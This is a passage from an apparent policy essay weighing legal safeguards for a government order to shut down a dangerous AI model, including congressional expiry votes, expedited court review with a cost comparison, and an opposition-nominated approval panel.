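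**Expiry and a later vote.** An expiry date does not slow the first order either. The outcome when Congress does nothing matters most. Congress originally gave itself the power to end a presidential emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such arrangements unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

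A shutdown order that lapsed after 30 days unless Congress approved it would avoid this problem, because a president cannot veto a failure to act. But senators could then end a needed shutdown by filibustering the approval, so the law would have to guarantee a vote by a set date and by simple majority. Fast track uses both rules, and here they would help a majority review an official's decision. Fast track also bans amendments, and that rule would do more harm. Congress might want to keep a new model switched off but let hospitals use an older version, and an up-or-down vote would force it to accept or reject the whole order.

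The vote also has a political risk, since members would have to take a public position on a frightening and technical question. Some might vote with their party whatever the evidence. But a coalition that had voted for the order would find it harder to blame a single official later.

**Court review.** A court can review a shutdown order while the model is off, as the Kill Switch Act provides, or the law can suspend the order until the court rules. Suppose 80 per cent of orders are justified. A mistaken shutdown costs users *C* a day, and a dangerous model left running does *H* of damage a day. For each day of review, suspending every order saves 0.2 × *C* on average and costs 0.8 × *H*, so suspension is worthwhile only if *C* is more than four times *H*. If a shutdown costs users $100 million a day, for example, the dangerous model would have to do less than $25 million of damage a day. An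 order should therefore stay in force during review if the model could cause anything close to a catastrophe.

That makes a quick ruling more important, because a company and its customers bear all the losses from a mistake until the court corrects it. Even on an accelerated timetable, the same appeals court took about seven months in 2024 to decide TikTok's challenge to the law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it. Congress could require a ruling on an AI shutdown within, say, 14 days, and let major customers join the case. With only two weeks to rule on an AI model's intentions, a judge might defer to the government, but the government would at least have to explain its decision to someone it could not fire.

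**Opposition members.** Giving the opposition party a place in the decision is the only safeguard in the table that would probably delay the first order. Members of Congress could not serve in that role, because the Supreme Court has struck down a board on which they helped carry out federal policy. But a law could create a panel of five people on permanent call, two nominated by the opposition's leaders, and let any three approve a shutdown. If the panel did not answer within two hours, the secretary could go ahead.

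Under that rule, the opposition's nominees could not block an order alone, but they would see the evidence before the public did and could say afterwards whether it was genuine. Their word might make the decision seem fairer, as an opposition leader's did in the Norwegian experiment. But if both nominees voted no and the secretary acted anyway, opponents of the shutdown would have two well-informed witnesses on their side, though the public ought to hear from them if the evidence really was weak.
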